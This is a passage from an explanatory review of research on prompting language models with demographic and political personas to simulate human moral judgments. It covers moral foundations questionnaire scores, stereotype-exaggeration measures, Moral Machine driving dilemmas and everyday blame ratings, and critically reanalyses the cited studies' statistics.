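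Prompt length doesn't explain the contraction. When the researchers kept the attributes fixed and lengthened the description from 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 2,000, the distances in Qwen-72B ranged from 9.9 to 15.4 and didn't decline. Agreement with human moral judgments also barely changed when ten personas received another 1,200 to 1,500 tokens of detail about the same attributes. The best persona's agreement fell from 0.82 to 0.78, and the worst persona's stayed near 0.43. Expanding a list of attributes into a life story therefore seems to achieve little if the story adds no new facts, though interviews with real people do add them.

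### Hidden states and moral answers

Personas with similar hidden states need not give similar answers. Whether a model answers "acceptable" or "wrong" depends roughly on where its hidden state lies along one direction. A small shift in that direction can change the probability of "acceptable" from 27% to 73%, while a much larger shift at right angles to it changes nothing. Two personas could therefore have very different hidden states because one writes more formally, yet give the same moral verdict. The averaging makes moral differences especially hard to see, because 47 of the 72 questions concern advertising, brands and websites.

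Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested actual answers to Moral Machine dilemmas. The correlation between human and simulated group distances was −0.30 for the tuned Llama-3.2-90B and −0.29 for the tuned Qwen-72B, so the human groups that disagreed most tended to be slightly closer together in the simulation. The correlation was also −0.29 for Llama's base version, so tuning can't be the whole explanation. It was −0.07 for Qwen-72B's base version, and 0.09 and −0.07 for the two versions of Qwen3-8B.

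These results are poor, but the test was hard because it used only pairs of human groups that disagree strongly. Selecting such pairs also favors small groups, whose measured distances are often large by chance, and a group defined by four attributes can be very small. The test also doesn't compare short profiles with long ones, so it can't confirm that adding attributes makes moral answers converge. Suchecki and Florès found the opposite of convergence when they gave detailed profiles to GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the profiles influenced the answers too much.

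Gender was the most stable attribute on the Moral Machine and education was the most stable on US opinion questions, meaning that combinations built on them stayed closer to human answers. Income and political identity often made the fit worse, particularly together. In Qwen-72B, though, politics worked well when added to gender, but not when combined with religion. Ten personas built from stable combinations were 15.8 apart on average in that model, compared with 5.9 for ten built from unstable ones. The researchers searched through many combinations and kept those that scored well, so some may have scored well by chance. The combinations would need testing on new questions before anyone relied on them.

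### Three ways to collect a distribution

After choosing a persona, a researcher can get a distribution of answers by sampling replies repeatedly, reading the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, or asking the model for percentages.

Repeated sampling is closest to running a survey, but it is slow and noisy. If the model's true rate of answering "acceptable" is 70%, the rate measured from a hundred runs will typically be off by four or five percentage points. Reading the probabilities of the answer tokens (the letters A to D, say) avoids that noise. If the model's reply begins with the letter and the temperature is 1, the sampled rates would converge to exactly these probabilities with enough runs. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* checked this on OLMo-2-7B and found an average distance of only 0.034 between the token probabilities and 100 sampled answers.

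Sampling and token probabilities therefore have the same weakness, because instruction-tuned models put too much probability on one answer. In the same study, Llama-3.3-70B gave a single option more than 99.9% of the probability in 88% of cases. It often chose the group's most popular answer but showed almost none of the disagreement within the group, an error that a researcher who checked only the top answer would miss.

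Token probabilities can also be misleading. A model may favor the letter A whatever it stands for, or begin its reply with "My answer is", in which case the first token isn't an answer. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of collecting answers, using ten open models and 32 million simulated responses to political surveys in the United States and Germany. They reversed the options and switched between letters and full text, then measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when the model had to write out one of the permitted answers.

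The percentages a model states usually match human distributions better than its token probabilities do. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, measured the error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option. GPT-4's stated percentages had an error of 0.23, while its token probabilities had an error of 0.55, worse than the 0.36 from giving every option equal weight. Asking for 30 simulated answers in one reply gave an error of 0.28. Token probabilities were also badly off when the researchers told models exactly how biased a coin was and asked for a flip, so ignorance about the group can't be the only reason for the error.

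Ahnert and colleagues asked models for percentages for each simulated respondent and averaged them within groups. Compared with first-token probabilities, this reduced the error by 0.22 and 0.30 in two German election surveys, but made no clear difference for US vote choice. Having models reason before answering didn't consistently help.

A model that states accurate percentages for a group's answers may not follow them when it answers as a member of that group. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) gave three open models country personas and compared their stated percentages with their token probabilities on World Values Survey questions. The most likely answer differed for 37% of questions. The token probabilities were too concentrated, with an entropy (a measure of how evenly answers are spread) of 0.17 to 0.51, against 0.77 for people. The stated percentages were slightly too even,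 at 0.83 to 0.87.

A model can score well by spreading its percentages evenly over the options, even if it knows nothing about the group. Without a persona, OLMo-3.1-32B's percentages matched Mongolia second best of 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so an evenly spread guess fits them well. Scores based on percentages, like any others, therefore need to be compared with the unprompted model's score. Because percentages are given separately for each question, they also can't show whether the same simulated people condemn both fare-dodging and tax fraud.

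*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) tested how much such choices can affect a published result by rerunning one of the studies in "Out of One, Many" under many plausible configurations. The best configuration recovered the human associations between answers fairly well, but others did much worse or failed to produce usable data. In general, how well a configuration did on one feature of the data didn't predict how well it did on another. Nine prompt types, two phrasings and three ways of collecting answers make 54 configurations for a single model. Picking the best one after seeing the human answers will make almost any model look more faithful than it is, so researchers should choose the configuration on one set of questions and test it on another.

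## Political personas and the moral foundations questionnaire

American liberals and conservatives tend to score differently on the moral foundations questionnaire, which has two halves. In one, people rate how relevant certain considerations, such as whether someone was cruel, are when they decide what is right or wrong. In the other, they rate how much they agree with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". Both halves use a six-point scale, usually scored from 0 to 5, and the score for each foundation is the average of the answers to its items.

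*Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) reports four studies in which liberals endorsed harm and fairness more than the other three foundations, whereas conservatives endorsed all five more equally. One study used 2,212 volunteers from the research website Project Implicit, with a median age of 28. Of these, 1,174 called themselves liberal and 500 conservative. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) lists these volunteers' scores for each half of the questionnaire. The following figures are averages of the two halves.

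| Foundation | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap (conservatives minus liberals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 3.76 | 3.20 | −0.56 |
| Fairness | 3.77 | 3.08 | −0.69 |
| Loyalty | 2.22 | 2.52 | +0.30 |
| Authority | 2.41 | 3.23 | +0.82 |
| Purity | 1.98 | 3.03 | +1.05 |

Standard deviations within the two groups ranged from 0.7 to 1.1. Even on purity, where the gap is largest, many conservatives score lower than many liberals.

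Political differences may also be larger among the volunteers than among the public. Graham and colleagues compared the volunteers with a national telephone survey of 1,001 people that used a shorter version of the questionnaire. In the relevance half, the political gaps on harm and fairness were about 0.35 in the national survey, against 0.57 and 0.67 among the volunteers. The shorter questionnaire could explain some of this difference. But even a model that matched the volunteers exactly might overstate the political gap in the country.

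The same volunteers also filled in parts of the questionnaire as "a typical liberal" or "a typical conservative" would, which is close to what we ask a model to do with a persona prompt. They got the direction of every difference between the two groups right but exaggerated the size, giving an average difference of 1.34 points when the actual average was 0.68. Liberals exaggerated the most. People therefore caricature political groups too, including their own, and we can compare the models' exaggeration with theirs.

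### Early results on political labels

The first experiments tested whether a political label changes a model's moral answers. In *Moral Mimicry* (2022), Simmons gave language models a political identity and a short scenario, then had them judge an action and argue for the verdict. The arguments drew more on the moral foundations associated with the assigned identity, according to *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues used the questionnaire itself and found that prompts could make a model exhibit the foundations of a known political ideology. The prompts also affected a donation task, where models told to prioritize the harm foundation donated 39% less than models told to prioritize loyalty.

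These results show that models associate the correct moral foundations with each political side. They are now mainly of historical interest, because a persona can shift a model's answers in the correct direction while the gap between the sides is still far too small or far too large.

### Stated ideology and biographies

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues, in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, compared simulated answers with the volunteers' scores. They tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and Wizard-Vicuna-30B, an open model with few guardrails, under three conditions:

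1. The model answered with no persona.
2. The model answered from the perspective of someone with a liberal or conservative ideology, "while not centering or emphasizing this theme".
3. The model received an ideology and a short biography, such as that of a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in small-town Iowa.

The researchers pooled the answers of all four models, so we can't tell from their results whether one model did much better than the others. They measured each error with d, here the difference between the simulated and human averages divided by a standard deviation that combines the two sets of answers. If both sets follow a bell curve with the same spread, a d of 0.8 means about 79% of simulated conservatives score above the average real conservative, and a d of 2.3 means about 99% do.

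When prompts stated only an ideology, simulated liberals scored within 0.33 standard deviations of real liberals on every foundation, while simulated conservatives differed from real conservatives by 0.49 to 0.84. With biographies, the match changed little for liberals, whose largest gap was 0.54, but became much worse for conservatives, whose gaps were 2.30 on purity and 2.64 on authority.

Those two figures look worse than the errors in points because d also depends on the spread. The biographical conservatives overshot by 1.38 points on purity and 1.13 on loyalty, yet d was 2.30 for purity and only 0.89 for loyalty. Dividing points by d gives the standard deviation used in each case, which was 0.60 for purity and 1.27 for loyalty. Real conservatives had a standard deviation of about 1 on purity, so the simulated ones must have agreed with each other much more than real ones do. The d of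 2.30 therefore reflects both an exaggerated average and too little variation. Divided by the real conservatives' standard deviations, the errors are about 1.3 for loyalty, 1.4 for purity and 1.8 for authority. All three are large, but those for purity and loyalty are similar.

The stated conservatives erred differently, scoring higher than real conservatives on all five foundations. These included harm (by 0.80) and fairness (by 0.63), on which a caricature of a conservative would score lower. The unprompted models also scored higher than both human groups on all five. Telling the models to answer as a conservative changed their average by at most 0.34 on any foundation, whereas telling them to answer as a liberal lowered authority by 1.59 and purity by 1.67. Much of the stated conservatives' error therefore seems to be a default tendency to agree with moral statements, which the conservative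 prompt barely changed.

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues don't report the gaps between their simulated liberals and conservatives, but we can calculate them from how far each group moved from the unprompted answers. The table compares these gaps with those between real liberals and conservatives, and with those people produced when they imagined typical partisans. Each gap is the conservative average minus the liberal average.

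| Foundation | Real gap | People imagining typical partisans | Models, stated ideology | Models, ideology and biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | −0.56 | −1.15 | +0.03 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | −0.69 | −1.41 | −0.14 | −0.32 |
| Loyalty | +0.30 | +0.87 | +0.89 | +1.58 |
| Authority | +0.82 | +1.54 | +1.55 | +2.74 |
| Purity | +1.05 | +1.72 | +1.50 | +2.57 |

On loyalty, authority and purity, the stated-ideology personas exaggerated the differences between the two sides about as much as people do. Personas with biographies exaggerated them far more, with a loyalty gap more than five times the real one and an authority gap more than three times the real one. On harm and fairness, the simulated groups were too similar, whereas people exaggerate those differences as well. A single score for the whole questionnaire would average these opposite errors and could make the personas look fairly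 accurate.

One possible reason for the convergence is that developers train chat models to give weight to harm and fairness, and this training shapes the models' answers in any role. Research on models without personas offers some support. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models, up to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, rate how wrong the behavior was in 116 short scenarios. Compared with a national sample of Americans, the models on average rated violations of care and fairness as more wrong and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less wrong.

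The low severity ratings on authority and purity seem to conflict with the high unprompted scores that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found, but the tasks differ. A model that tends to agree with general statements will score high on every foundation of the questionnaire, but that tendency gives it no basis for rating how wrong it is to ignore a curfew. So how far a persona has to move a model depends on the test as well as the model. Kirgis also found that, for most developers, larger and more capable models were further from the human average, so we can't assume that newer models start out closer.

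### Are the biographies a fair test?

The choice of biographies could explain some of what looks like models caricaturing conservatives. The researchers chose traits that were common among liberals or conservatives in Pew surveys, then combined them. They designed seven of the 14 conservative biographies to be highly typical, with seven to nine such traits each, but only three of the 14 liberal ones. All 14 conservatives live in rural areas or small towns, 12 have a stated Protestant or Catholic faith, and none has a college degree. The liberals are all non-religious, and 12 of them are 35 or younger. One biography, of a Catholic seamstress in rural New Mexico, is a liberal example in the paper's text but a conservative one in its full list.

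The people in these biographies are not a random sample of either side. Real conservatives who go to church in rural Mississippi may well care more about purity and authority than conservatives who take psychology tests online, so part of the difference could be accurate. A fair comparison would require data from real people who match each biography, which the study doesn't have.

The volunteers' data allow a rough check of whether stronger conservatism explains the overshoot. Volunteers who chose the most conservative option on the seven-point political scale averaged 3.20 on purity and 3.48 on authority, only 0.2 to 0.3 points above conservatives overall. The biographical personas averaged about 4.4 and 4.6, so stronger conservatism would explain only a small part of the overshoot. Religion and rural life could explain more, but they would have to raise scores far above those of the most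 conservative volunteers.

The age of the human data is another weakness. US politics has changed since 2009, and the real gaps may have grown, but the gap on authority would have had to more than triple to match the biographical personas. The paper also describes the scale inconsistently, as 1 to 6 in the text and 0 to 5 in the prompt. If the researchers had coded people and models differently, every simulated score would be off by one point. The close match for stated liberals makes this unlikely, and such an error wouldn't affect the gaps between simulated groups.

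### A formula for exaggeration

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, tested the same idea with newer human data and other models. Their explanation of caricature comes from research on human stereotypes. An attribute is representative of a group if it is much more common there than in a comparison group:

representativeness = share of the group with the attribute / share of the comparison group with it

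Only about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, but that is more than five times the worldwide rate, which is below 2%. Someone who judges by representativeness will overestimate how many Irish people are redheads, even though the stereotype has some basis in fact.

The same can happen with political answers. In the American National Election Studies, the most common Republican answer on defense spending was 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. The most representative answer was 6, which Republicans gave 2.36 times as often as Democrats. The actual Republican average was 4.69, but GPT-3.5 put it at 6.7. On another question, where the most common answer was also the most representative, no model overshot by more than 0.89. These results are consistent with the mechanism, but two questions are too few to establish it.

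To measure exaggeration, Jeoung and colleagues use this formula:

predicted average = (1 + γ) × own group's average − γ × other group's average

If γ is 0, the prediction is accurate. A positive γ moves the group's predicted average away from its rival's, and a negative γ moves it closer. Suppose Republicans average 4, Democrats average 3 and γ is 0.6. The predicted Republican average is 1.6 × 4 − 0.6 × 3 = 4.6. If the same γ applies to Democrats, their predicted average is 1.6 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and the gap grows from 1 to 2.2. When both groups have the same γ, the predicted gap is 1 + 2γ times the actual gap.

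The human answers to the moral foundations questionnaire came from 450 Democrats and 266 Republicans. The researchers reversed the scales for harm and fairness so that higher numbers always meant a more Republican answer. They ran each question 20 times. The table gives the average γ for Republicans, with its standard deviation across foundations or topics in parentheses.

| | Moral foundations questionnaire | Election survey |
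|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.02 (0.54) | 0.86 (1.74) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.27 (0.50) | 1.66 (0.86) |
| GPT-4 | 0.60 (1.13) | 0.89 (0.71) |
| Gemini Pro | 0.45 (0.67) | 1.66 (1.03) |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.33 (2.18) | 0.59 (2.19) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.90 (0.51) | 0.76 (1.75) |
| People | not measured | 0.44 (1.16) |

The questionnaire averages are uncertain because each covers only five foundations. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by √5, which for GPT-4 is about 0.5, nearly as large as its γ of 0.60. Only Qwen2.5's γ is clearly above zero. Llama 3 8B erred in the opposite direction, placing Republicans below their real averages on loyalty, authority and purity.

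The averages also hide differences between foundations, which Jeoung and colleagues list for Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini. On loyalty, γ was positive in all four models and reached 2.14 in GPT-4. On harm, it ranged from −0.55 to 0.06, so the models placed Republicans about where they really were or closer to Democrats. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' personas show the same contrast between loyalty and harm, with different models and a different human sample. Purity is less consistent, since only GPT-4 exaggerated it in Jeoung and colleagues' study.

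The γ for loyalty may be high partly because the real gap is small, since γ is the size of the miss divided by that gap. With the volunteers' gaps from 2009, overshooting by 0.3 points would give a γ of 1 on loyalty and 0.29 on purity.

On the election survey, every model exaggerated Republican positions more than people did. There is no such comparison for the questionnaire, but we can apply the formula to the volunteers who answered as a typical conservative. Their γ averages about 1.0 over the five foundations, higher than any model's in the table. The samples differ, and conservatives aren't the same group as Republicans. Still, it would be premature to say that models stereotype the two sides' moral foundations more than people do.

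These prompts weren't persona prompts, either. On the election topics, the model had to place the Republicans or Democrats on the scale. On the questionnaire, it had to estimate how relevant the party would find a consideration or how far it would agree with a statement. Real respondents, by contrast, had answered for themselves. A party's platform may be more extreme than its supporters' views, so a model that placed the party correctly would appear to exaggerate those views. This is less of a problem for the questionnaire, since parties don't have platforms on chastity or cruelty the way they do on defense. The results are best read as evidence about what models associate with each side, which may or may not affect their answers when they adopt a persona.

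### Warning the model against stereotypes

People can sometimes correct a biased judgment once they know about the bias. Jeoung and colleagues tried three ways of getting models to do the same. The first was to explain, in a warning before the question, how representativeness leads to stereotypes. The second asked the model to give reasons for its answer. The third, which they call feedback, showed the model its first answer along with the explanation and asked for a revised one.

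They scored the results with a different measure, κ. To calculate it, they took the answer most representative of Republicans in the model's output and divided its representativeness by the share of real Republicans who gave that answer. A higher κ is meant to indicate more stereotyping. The same calculation on the human answers to the moral foundations questionnaire gives a κ of 23.

| κ on the questionnaire | No intervention | Warning | Reasons | Feedback |
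|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 192 | 57 | 67 | 40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72 | 29 | 37 | 53 |
| GPT-4 | 157 | 48 | 49 | 18 |
| Gemini Pro | 59 | 43 | 51 | 31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19 | 14 | 21 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20 | 21 | 21 | 10 |

All three interventions lowered κ in the first four models, and feedback usually lowered it most. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 started below the human value and changed little, except for Qwen2.5 after feedback. On the election survey, asking for reasons gave the lowest κ in three of the six models, feedback in two and the warning in one.

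κ is a poor measure of the size of the gap. Suppose a model answers 4 for Republicans and 3 for Democrats in all 20 runs. The researchers add one to every count to avoid dividing by zero, so the representativeness of the answer 4 is (20 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 21. A model that always answered 6 for Republicans and 1 for Democrats would also get 21, although its gap is five times as large. The measure mostly reflects whether the model's answers for the two parties overlap. If a warning makes the answers more varied, κ will fall even if the averages don't change.

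A warning is easy to add to a persona prompt, so it is worth trying, but these results don't establish that it brings the simulated gap closer to the real one. Testing that would require comparing the averages, or γ, before and after the warning, and checking harm and fairness separately, because a warning that shrinks every difference would make convergence on those foundations worse.

### One-line personas and newer models

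Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, reduced the persona to a single line, such as "You are a politically and ethically Conservative." He ran the questionnaire 50 times for each persona on 12 open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Phi and Qwen families, and compared the scores with three human samples, two from Graham and coauthors and one from South Korea. On average, liberal personas scored 0.67 points away from human liberals, and conservative personas scored 0.97 points away from human conservatives. Larger models weren't consistently closer to the human scores.

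Münker's detailed results suggest that the word "conservative" made models answer more conservatively than real conservatives do. For at least eight of the 12 models, the "moderate" persona's answers were closer than the "conservative" persona's to those of the conservatives in the 2009 sample, so a researcher using those models to imitate conservatives would have done better to ask for a moderate. However, the prompt's instructions about the scale may have contributed. They described a scale from 0 to 5 but told the model to reply with a number from 1 to 5, which ruled out the strongest disagreement.

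All the political personas in these experiments ran on models from 2024 or earlier. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave the questionnaire to 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, under 100 personas from an existing collection. The average answer to a question typically varied by 0.7 to 1.0 points between personas, and this variation was similar across developers. Developers' models differed far more in how consistently they answered the same question under the same persona. At a temperature of 0.1, the standard deviation of repeated answers was typically about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for Grok 4.

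Newer models therefore still change their moral answers readily when they take on a role. Political labels also influence models when they describe the user instead of the persona. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that a user's stated ideology shifted models' positions on political topics more than the user's race, gender, age or education did. Neither study compares political personas with real liberals and conservatives, so neither shows whether newer models still exaggerate the gaps on loyalty, authority and purity.

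## Personas in driving dilemmas and everyday conflicts

In the Moral Machine's driving dilemmas, volunteers' choices depended very little on their politics, religion, income or education, so a model that simulates these groups accurately should give nearly the same answers whichever group it represents. Political personas should differ on the moral foundations questionnaire, because real liberals and conservatives answer it differently.

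### What the volunteers chose

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Its website showed driving dilemmas in sessions of 13. Two set humans against pets, and two more tested each of five differences between the characters, namely age, gender, fitness, social status and number. The remaining dilemma was entirely random. The site also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

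This random variation let the researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately. They used the average marginal component effect, which is the probability that people spare characters with a feature minus the probability that they spare characters with the opposite feature, averaged over the other features of the dilemmas. Suppose volunteers face 1,000 dilemmas between young and elderly people, and spare the young in 745 and the elderly in 255. The effect of youth is then 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49, the value the researchers found. An effect of 0 means no preference, and a negative effect means a preference for the other side. If volunteers spared the young 5 percentage points more often, the effect would rise by 0.10.

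The volunteers' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Nearly half a million also reported their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues put all six characteristics into one regression for each preference, and none changed any preference by as much as 0.1 (per standard deviation, for characteristics measured on a scale). The most notable differences were that men had a weaker preference for sparing women, and that religious people had a stronger preference for sparing humans over pets. No characteristic reversed a preference. For example, conservatives and progressives both favored higher-status characters over lower-status ones.

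Countries differed more. Volunteers in a cluster of mostly East Asian and Islamic countries had a much weaker preference for sparing the young than volunteers elsewhere, so there is more reason to expect differences between nationality personas than between political ones.

The Moral Machine volunteers were mostly college-educated men in their 20s and 30s. Reweighting the US respondents to match the census on age, gender, income and education changed the direction or rank of only one preference. Another objection is to the task itself. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) reports several studies with a revised format and concludes that people's apparent wish to treat lives unequally comes from the forced choice between two groups. The Moral Machine shows which side people favor when they have to choose, but they might reject the same preference as a rule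 for real cars. Models face the same forced choice, so we can still compare their answers with people's.

### Fourteen personas in the same dilemmas

Kim and colleagues generated 10,000 dilemmas with the method that Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, had used to compare models with people. GPT-4o (the May 2024 version), GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 2 chat model answered them without a persona and under 14 personas, which formed opposing pairs on seven attributes:

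- age (32 to 75, or 18 to 21)
- education (high school, or a PhD)
- gender (man or woman)
- income (above $80,000 a year, or below $10,000)
- politics (conservative or progressive)
- religion (very religious or non-religious)
- culture (ten nationalities classed as Western, or ten classed as Eastern)

Each persona's nine effects form a profile of its preferences. To compare two profiles, a and b, the researchers calculated the straight-line distance between them:

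distance = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₉ − b₉)²]

GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart. That is the distance between two profiles that differ by 0.48 on one preference and agree on the rest, or that differ by 0.16 on all nine. Politics also produced an especially large gap in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and those models' other pairs of personas were further apart than GPT-4o's. Among the volunteers, age and gender produced the largest distances, while conservatives and progressives differed only slightly.

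Much of the gap between GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas came from social status. Without a persona, the model preferred to spare higher-status characters, as people do. The conservative persona kept that preference, but the progressive persona favored lower-status characters instead of valuing everyone equally, which would have produced an effect near 0. Real progressives on the site favored higher-status characters. The progressive persona was a clear caricature, because the model turned a supposed political difference into opposite choices about whom to save.

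Kim and colleagues suggest this could be a form of political sycophancy. But their prompt describes the role the model should play and contains nothing about the user, so a stereotype of how progressives think seems a simpler explanation.

The comparison may overstate the caricature. The volunteers placed themselves on a sliding scale from conservative to progressive, and many chose a neutral position, so the human groups may include people with mild views, whereas "a conservative person" suggests someone more committed. Comparing the personas with volunteers near the ends of the scale would show how much this matters.

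### How much of the gap could be noise

Random variation in a model's answers adds to the distance between its personas. Kim and colleagues ran the GPT models at temperature 1, so even two identical personas would have had a measured distance above zero. Such random variation adds almost nothing to the volunteers' distances.

We can use the number of dilemmas to estimate how far apart two identical personas would be by chance. Awad and colleagues gave each of the six character features (species, age, gender, fitness, status and number) an equal number of dilemmas. If Kim and colleagues' 10,000 dilemmas follow the same design, each of these features has about 1,667. An effect estimated from n dilemmas has a standard error of at most 1/√n, or about 0.024 here. The other three features vary across many more of the dilemmas, so their errors are mostly smaller. The squared errors for all nine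 features and both personas add up to about 0.0086, so two identical personas would typically be up to √0.0086 ≈ 0.09 apart.

| True distance | Distance we would expect to measure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.47 | 0.48 |

Noise therefore accounts for about 0.01 of GPT-4o's political gap. It makes up a much larger share of small gaps, so some of the differences between GPT-4o's other personas may be partly noise.

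Llama 2's results are much less reliable because it often refused to choose. It gave valid answers to only 7% of the dilemmas with the conservative persona and 6% with the very religious one, compared with 93% without a persona. That leaves roughly 120 and 100 answers per character feature, respectively. By the same calculation, noise alone could put its conservative and progressive personas about 0.27 apart, and its religious and non-religious ones about 0.28. The dilemmas it answered may also be unusual, which more runs wouldn't fix. GPT-4o gave valid answers at least 90% of the time.

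### Whether a persona resembles its own group

Kim and colleagues also measured how far each persona was from the volunteers it was supposed to represent. Lower numbers are better.

| Distance from the human profile | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.852 | 1.015 | 1.225 |
| Older | 0.707 | 0.771 | 1.278 |
| Younger | 0.954 | 0.894 | 1.315 |
| Less educated | 0.869 | 0.931 | 1.242 |
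| More educated | 0.884 | 0.867 | 1.179 |
| Woman | 0.878 | 0.915 | 1.177 |
| Man | 0.736 | 0.860 | 1.278 |
| Higher income | 0.912 | 0.862 | 1.212 |
| Lower income | 0.847 | 0.976 | 1.122 |
| Conservative | 0.901 | 1.077 | 1.174 |
| Progressive | 1.160 | 0.994 | 1.259 |
| Non-religious | 0.806 | 0.929 | 1.300 |
| Very religious | 0.962 | 0.945 | 1.313 |
| Western | 0.837 | 0.783 | 1.095 |
| Eastern | 0.717 | 0.694 | 1.180 |

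A persona lowered GPT-4o's distance in six of 14 cases, GPT-3.5's in 13 and Llama 2's in seven. However, each persona has a score against its own group, while the unprompted model in the first row has only one score, against the volunteers as a whole, so that row isn't quite the right baseline. To tell whether the progressive persona helped, we would need the distance between the unprompted model and progressive volunteers.

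The progressive persona almost certainly made GPT-4o a worse match for progressives than it was with no persona. The persona's distance from progressives was 0.308 greater than the unprompted model's distance from all volunteers. By the triangle inequality, the unprompted model's distances from progressives and from all volunteers can differ by no more than the distance between those two groups. The persona could therefore have improved the match only if progressives were more than 0.308 from the volunteers as a whole. Even a difference of 0.1 on all nine preferences would put them only 0.3 away, and the real differences are probably much smaller.

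Most of GPT-4o's other changes are harder to interpret because each score has a standard error of up to 0.024, so differences below about 0.07 could be chance. By that standard, the older, male and Eastern personas were clearly closer to people than the unprompted model was, and the younger, progressive and very religious personas were clearly further away.

A persona can also move a model's answers closer to a group's without drawing on any information about that group. GPT-3.5's answers moved closer to people's under almost every persona, including both older and younger ones. Kim and colleagues noticed that several of GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's preferences shifted in the same direction under every persona, for example toward sparing pedestrians and away from sparing women. Adding a persona may therefore have changed these models' answers whatever group it described. An uninformative persona,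 such as "You are a person", would have been a useful control.

The scores in the table also mostly measure how far the models are from people in general. If older and younger volunteers are 0.1 apart, a persona's distances from the two groups can differ by at most 0.1. So we can't tell from the older persona's score of 0.707 whether it resembles older people more than younger ones. The researchers could have answered that with the data they already had by scoring every persona against its opposite group as well as its own.

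All three models are now old. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same nine factors and distance measure, but compares models with the volunteers as a whole. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested somewhat newer models with demographic personas, and the weak or negative correlations they found between group distances came partly from these dilemmas. Neither study shows whether a current frontier model would still reverse its preference on social status when told to be progressive.

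### Blame in everyday quarrels

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, personas judged conflicts between friends, relatives and partners. The researchers chose 131 AITA posts on which human judges had split evenly between blaming the post's author and blaming the other people involved. They ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B with 500 personas, each combining an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The models rated each case from 1 (the author is to blame) to 5 (the others are).

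Age, ideology and personality had statistically significant effects in GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, and gender and country also did in GPT-4o. Social class had no statistically significant effect. Older personas blamed the author slightly more than younger ones, and male personas blamed the author more than female and non-binary ones. Chinese personas were the harshest on the author and French personas the most lenient. "Authoritarian-right" personas blamed the author most and "libertarian-left" personas least.

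A statistically significant difference could still be small here, because 500 personas judging 131 cases give about 65,500 ratings per model. If the test treated each rating as independent, a difference of 0.03 points between two ideologies would have been significant in GPT-4o. GPT-4o's averages also give a rough upper limit on the difference. A random 100 of the personas averaged 2.72, and every group averaged less than the unprompted model's 2.86. With four ideologies of about equal size, the harshest and the most lenient could therefore be at most about 0.56 points apart.

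Other changes to the prompt had effects of a similar size or larger:

| Change | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a persona | 2.86 → 2.72 | 2.61 → 2.71 |
| Reversing the order of the two options | 2.72 → 2.59 | 2.71 → 3.05 |
| Answering as the author instead of the author's opponent | 1.82 → 3.30 | 2.28 → 3.83 |

For Llama, swapping the order of the options moved the average more than three times as far as adding a persona did. Putting the model in the author's place instead of the opponent's moved both models' judgments by about 1.5 points. This effect isn't necessarily a fault, since people defend themselves too, but it is far larger than the average effect of adding a persona.

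The personality descriptions weren't neutral either. The one for low agreeableness described the persona as "a person of distrust, immorality, selfishness", and the one for high openness included liberal views. Such descriptions are likely to affect moral judgments. The prompt also told the model that its judgment should reflect every aspect of its identity, which may have led it to exaggerate.

The researchers had no human subgroup data to compare with their results, because the dataset doesn't record the age, gender or politics of the people who judged the posts. They instead used findings from psychology, such as evidence that older adults judge accidental harm more severely. At best, these findings support the direction of a few effects. They can't establish whether older people would blame these particular posters more, or by how much. The even split among human judges doesn't reveal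 group differences either, since the two sides could have had the same mix of ages and politics. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, which estimated the demographics of Reddit's judges, comes closer to a direct test.

When personas disagreed about a case, the researchers also had them debate it for up to five rounds. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones, and in the reported confidence results, every demographic group became more confident. Again, there were no debates between real people with these attributes for comparison.

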